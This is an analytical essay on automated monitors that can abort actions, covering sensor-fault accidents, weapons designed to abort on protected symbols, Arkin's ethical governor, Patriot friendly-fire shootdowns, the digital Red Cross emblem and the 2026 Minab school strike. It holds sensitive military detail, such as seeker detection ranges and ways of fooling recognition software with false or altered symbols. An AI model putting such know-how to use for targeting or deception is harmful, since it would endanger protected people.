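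The inquiry recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data (European Space Agency, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). The agency agreed, and announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the units would no longer shut down their processors on detecting a fault. Keeping the processors running would have saved flight 501, but it is risky as a general rule. On Qantas 72, the faulty unit kept sending data, and the data caused the injuries. A unit that keeps running after a fault must also signal to the receiving computer how reliable its data is.

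### What accident reports leave out

One well-documented accident is enough to prove a design can fail in a particular way. The Ariane inquiry recovered both units from the wreckage, read the details of the error from their memories and reproduced it in simulation. Engineers can then look for the same flaw in other systems, even if they don't know how common it is.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often monitors fail, because investigators choose cases by outcome. Suppose a monitor prevents 99 accidents and causes one. Investigators will study the one it caused, but most of the 99 it prevented may never be recorded. Anyone who relied on accident reports alone would conclude that the monitor only does harm.

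Failures that hurt nobody get little attention. The Lion Air aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight but landed safely. According to the summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem before the next flight. The data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had developed the same fault on the same aircraft two years earlier, without affecting the flight path. In Tempe, Uber's operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, without incident.

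The Qantas report is unusual because it gives a rate. The ATSB knows of one pitch-down from this flaw in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. With only one event, the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The rate also excludes false interventions by the flight computers that had other causes. Judging whether the protection made the aircraft safer overall would also require knowing how many stalls it had prevented, and prevented stalls do not normally lead to investigations.

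Reports also can't measure how much each cause contributed. KNKT lists nine contributing factors for flight 610. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT counts anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so the single sensor is on the same list as much smaller factors. Experts can draw different lessons from the same facts. Lions traced the loss of Ariane 5 mainly to errors in the specification and design of its software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, accepted the sequence of events but treated the loss as a system engineering failure, which would mean that better programming alone would not have prevented it.

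## Proposals and evidence for weapons that abort an attack

Galliott and Scholz propose weapons with what they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People would choose the target, and the weapon would abort the attack only if it detected a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a sign of surrender, or a hospital, school or place of worship whose location its programmers had stored.

Unlike minimally-just AI (MinAI), maximally-just AI would work out everything that morality permits or requires, including whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. A machine that has to make such judgments can introduce fatal errors of its own. A MinAI weapon that fails to notice a hospital does only what it would have done without a monitor, and one that wrongly aborts an attack usually just wastes a missile. This is a good reason to prefer the minimal aim, as long as the missile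 has somewhere safe to go and the people choosing targets don't become less careful.

Some items on the list are easier to detect than others. Checking a stored location requires only navigation and an up-to-date list of locations, while reading a symbol requires a camera with a clear view. Recognising surrender requires interpreting what people are doing, perhaps from a few seconds of blurred video.

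Galliott and Scholz's example of a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it would be even harder for a monitor. A passenger train carries no protected symbol and is not a fixed site, so the monitor would have to recognise the train itself. The example resembles NATO's attack at Grdelica, Serbia, in April 1999. NATO's commander said the officer steering the weapon by its camera noticed the train less than a second before impact.

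Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Galliott and Scholz think adding MinAI to an existing weapon would require a new review, and suggest that the ability to recognise protected objects could become a recommended standard. They also want developers to share the code and training images, so that poorer countries can afford the monitor and outsiders can test it. Enemies could study it too, but they might do so even if it were secret, and secrecy would reduce testing by others.

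### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, had earlier proposed a monitor that would have to judge much more. In an essay for The World (2013), he assumed that wars will continue and armies will use autonomous weapons in them. He argued that combat now often moves too fast for people to make fully informed decisions about lethal force, and cited a Surgeon General's report on soldiers' ethical failures.

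Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype that can veto the lethal actions of an armed robot. It works in this order:

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and data from military networks into logical statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle".
3. It compares these statements with the prohibitions in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
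4. It checks whether the orders for this mission call for such an attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
5. If the target is legitimate, it assesses whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.
6. It passes the command to the weapon only if the attack has met every condition.

Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, lists the governor as one of four parts of Arkin's design. Another part is meant to keep the controller from proposing unethical attacks, which would leave the governor as a second line of defence.

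The governor allows an attack only if there is a reason to, while a MinAI weapon goes ahead unless there is a reason to stop. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, makes a similar distinction for human operators in evidence to a British parliamentary committee. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he calls control "green-light" if nothing happens until a person approves, and "red-light" if the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. He prefers green-light control where people are likely to trust the AI too much.

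Suppose a drone's rules forbid attacks on cemeteries, and it finds enemy fighters gathered in one. The governor blocks the attack if its data mark the place as a cemetery. If the map is wrong, the governor may follow every rule correctly and still allow the attack. A demonstration of the prototype can show that its rules work as intended, but not how often a robot's sensors and maps would be accurate.

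Enemark objects that a machine can detect the shape of a rifle without being able to judge who is carrying it and why. He also argues that there is no common scale for weighing a human life against a military objective. Both are strong objections to the governor, which has to decide that an attack is justified, but weaker ones to MinAI, which can only cancel an attack that a person has already judged to be justified. A weapon looking for signs of surrender would still need some grasp of context to tell a white flag from washing on a line.

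### What a seeker can detect in time

A missile has to recognise the symbol while it still has room to turn. The missile in the earlier example flies at 300 metres per second and must begin its turn 850 metres from a hospital. Suppose its camera is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of five degrees, and its recognition software needs a symbol to be at least 20 pixels across in each direction. The missile can then recognise a symbol 5 metres wide from about 1,830 metres if the camera views it head-on.

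Many cruise missiles approach at a shallow angle, though, and a cross painted flat on a roof then looks squashed. From 20 degrees above the horizontal, it appears only a third as tall as it is:

| Symbol on the roof | Angle of view | Recognisable from | Time left before the turn must begin |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2 m wide | Straight on | 730 m | None |
| 5 m wide | Straight on | 1,830 m | 3.3 seconds |
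| 10 m wide | Straight on | 3,670 m | 9.4 seconds |
| 5 m wide | 20 degrees | 630 m | None |
| 10 m wide | 20 degrees | 1,250 m | 1.3 seconds |

A narrower camera view would make symbols recognisable from farther away but cover less ground. At 1,830 metres, the picture in this example is about 160 metres wide, so it would not include a hospital 200 metres to one side of the target.

Smoke from an earlier explosion could hide the symbol. Many seekers also use infrared cameras, which may not distinguish red paint from white. The rules annexed to the Additional Protocol therefore recommend a black primer under the red paint, which makes the symbol easier to identify in infrared. Bombs that steer only by satellite navigation have no camera, so their monitor could only compare the target's coordinates with a list.

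If it is too late to turn, the weapon could still disarm its warhead. In the example, a missile that recognises a 2-metre symbol from 730 metres is 2.4 seconds from impact, which is not enough time to turn but plenty to disarm. A one-tonne missile would still hit the hospital with about as much energy as 11 kilograms of TNT, not counting its remaining fuel. That could kill people in the rooms it hit, but a warhead of several hundred kilograms could destroy the building. Somebody would then have to remove the unexploded warhead.

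### Stopping a weapon after release

People can already stop or redirect many weapons in flight. The crew guiding a laser-guided bomb can move the laser spot to make the bomb land on empty ground. Operators can use a satellite link to redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, to a different target. Some versions of Israel's Spike missile send the seeker's picture to an operator, who can steer the missile away. All of these methods depend on a working link and on a person noticing the danger in time, which the officer at Grdelica failed to do.

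Near the end of its flight, Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, automatically compares the view from its infrared camera with stored information about the target. If it can't identify the target, it can fly to a crash point that planners selected in advance. This check helps when the missile has gone off course or the view is poor. But it tests only whether the missile has found the building that the planners chose, so it wouldn't prevent a strike on a hospital that they had mistaken for a barracks.

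Other weapons have fixed limits but no check of this kind. Enemark describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy can't fly outside a set boundary or beyond a set time, but its makers apparently did not design it to call off the attack if people come close to the radar.

### Fake symbols

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store to make missiles turn away. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the Additional Protocol forbids, and that armed forces could ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine. Once the targeting staff know about a false symbol, they can list it as expected so that the weapon ignores it. The first missile might still be wasted, but later ones would not.

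But if the staff mistake a real hospital for a fake, the weapon will ignore its symbol too. This mistake would be less likely if someone outside the targeting team had to approve each entry on the expected list.

Enemies might also use patterns that fool the recognition software but not people. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks resembling ordinary wear made a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. A second team showed that software that first finds the sign in the scene still recognised the altered signs. But other researchers fooled such detectors in 2018, so the second result is not very reassuring.

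These stop-sign experiments are the closest Galliott and Scholz come to test results. They don't report how often a missile would fail to recognise a Red Cross symbol or abort an attack by mistake. A useful trial would fly a real seeker towards marked and unmarked buildings, using both altered and unaltered symbols.

The false-abort rate matters because unexpected protected sites should be rare among targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of their war on Iran. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these had been a protected site with a visible symbol. A monitor that caught 80% of them and wrongly aborted 1% of the other attacks would have spared about 10 protected sites and stopped about 130 lawful attacks. By the override rule, such a monitor is worth using if hitting a protected site is more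 than about 13 times as bad as stopping a lawful attack. This is surely true when the lawful target is a fixed building that can be attacked again the next day.

### Missing symbols and careless commanders

Most places that the law protects have no symbol. The Red Cross and Red Crescent emblems mark medical services, but a hospital is protected even without one, and schools and homes have no such emblem. MinAI uses a symbol only as a reason to stop an attack, so the lack of one should never count as permission. But people who have seen a monitor abort several mistaken attacks may start to take it as confirmation that a target is lawful when the monitor doesn't intervene.

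Targeting staff may also check targets less carefully if they rely on the monitor. Suppose half of the protected sites they wrongly select have a symbol, and the monitor recognises 80% of these. It would then prevent 40% of the wrongful attacks. If relying on the monitor led staff to select two-thirds more protected sites by mistake, the benefit would disappear. Galliott and Scholz expect normal targeting procedures to control such risks. Enemark is less optimistic, and warns that people who work with AI may feel they have no choice but to trust it when they have too much information and too little time.

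Commanders keep their legal duties even when a weapon can abort an attack itself. Article 57 of the Additional Protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A monitor could make this duty more demanding, because a missile that can report a red cross gives its commander another feasible way to learn that the target is protected. Galliott and Scholz also propose that the weapon keep a log, which investigators could use to check whether anyone had ignored earlier aborts.

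### The digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital version of its emblem to help protect medical and humanitarian organisations from cyber operations (ICRC, 2026). The emblem would mark a hospital's computers so that military hackers could recognise and spare them. A digital emblem can carry a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it, whereas anyone can copy a painted cross.

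The work is at an early stage. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation chose a design called ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, but the emblem still needs recognition under international law. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) describes the launch of a new phase in Geneva in July 2026.

The technical standards are also unfinished. A working group of the IETF, which sets many of the internet's standards, has to produce a list of requirements, an architecture and a protocol, in that order. It had planned to begin the final round of comments on the requirements in November 2025, but they were still a draft in June 2026 (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Digital Emblems*, 2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, plans a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian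 Law Emblems*, for January 2028.

Even a finished digital emblem would be of little use to a missile in its last few seconds of flight. The planned protocol looks up emblems through the internet's domain name system, so the missile would need a network connection and data on which computers were in the building ahead. Targeting staff could instead do the lookup before launch. A radio beacon would work better for a missile, and the Additional Protocol already has rules for identifying protected units by radio signals and radar transponders. But a beacon can break down, lose power or reveal the position of people who want to stay hidden.

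### The Patriot shootdowns

Military aircraft have used such beacons for decades. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar station sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

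The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile diving at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry into the loss of the aircraft thought its IFF equipment had probably failed. The board also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles, which were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

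A missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy targets at about 4,000 to 1. If 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy target. The crew also had the computer's classification, but with so many friendly aircraft, even rare errors in it could produce more false targets than real ones.

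IFF could protect an aircraft only if its transponder worked, the air defense battery had the right codes and the signal got through. If any of these failed, the aircraft looked like an enemy. A hospital whose beacon had lost power would likewise look like a military target if targeting staff treated the missing signal as evidence against it. A missile that ignores missing signals would do no worse than one without a beacon receiver, though it would still hit the hospital.

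The battery also had a reason to fire quickly that does not apply to an attack on a building. If the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the battery's crew. A monitor that aborted every launch without proof that the target was hostile would have saved both aircraft, but it might also have let a real missile through.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that the attack also hit a nearby health clinic.

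The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* show a single compound in 2013 and a fence in 2016. AP (2026) also concluded from satellite images and maps that the school was part of the base before it was fenced off and converted. The school was easy to find online, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* traced several years of its activity there.

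The Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

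Explanations of what went wrong therefore depend largely on unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly attributes the failure to outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Other reports mention ignored warnings.

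It is also unclear how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the human analysts behind the target list. They say the base had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades, and that lawyers and other reviewers had opportunities to remove the school. EconoTimes relays a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The two accounts are compatible if Maven used the analysts' outdated records.

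If the records were the problem, a monitor that used the same records could not have helped. Two buildings could have identical entries in the target database even though one is a barracks and the other is a school that was part of a barracks in 2013. A monitor that uses only the database must treat them the same way. A stricter monitor would save the school only by also blocking attacks on the barracks and every other target with a similar entry. A better AI model would not change this, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two buildings.

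| Monitor | Could it have spared the school? |
|---|---|
| A second check of the target database | No, if the database listed the site as military |
| A camera check that the missile has found the chosen building | No, because the school was the chosen building |
| Recognition of a Red Cross or Red Crescent | Not unless the school had one, though it might have spared the clinic if its roof was marked |
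| A separately compiled list of schools | Yes, if the list included this one |
| Comparison of old and recent satellite images | Probably, because the fence and other changes were visible |
| A web search for the location | Probably, because the school had a website |

The checks most likely to have worked could have happened before launch. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare satellite images if something looks odd. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to ask. Running the comparison on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something odd first. The images would not have to be very recent, since the fence had been there for more than nine years.

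A shortage of time does not by itself explain the lack of such a check. The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. If a person needed half an hour to examine recent images of each target and search for it online, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. Software could do the first pass and send analysts only the sites that had changed. Many of these would still be bases, with only a minor change such as a new garage, but before launch an analyst could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes without wasting a missile.

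CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. A monitor could hold the order at that point until it had checked the site against independent sources. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

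Using more AI to choose targets is not a substitute for a monitor that can abort an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That software helped to find targets, so the result does not show how well a monitor that only rejects targets would work.

An override could also apply to a whole campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. A pause would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could have delayed attacks on other sites with equally old records until someone checked recent images of them.
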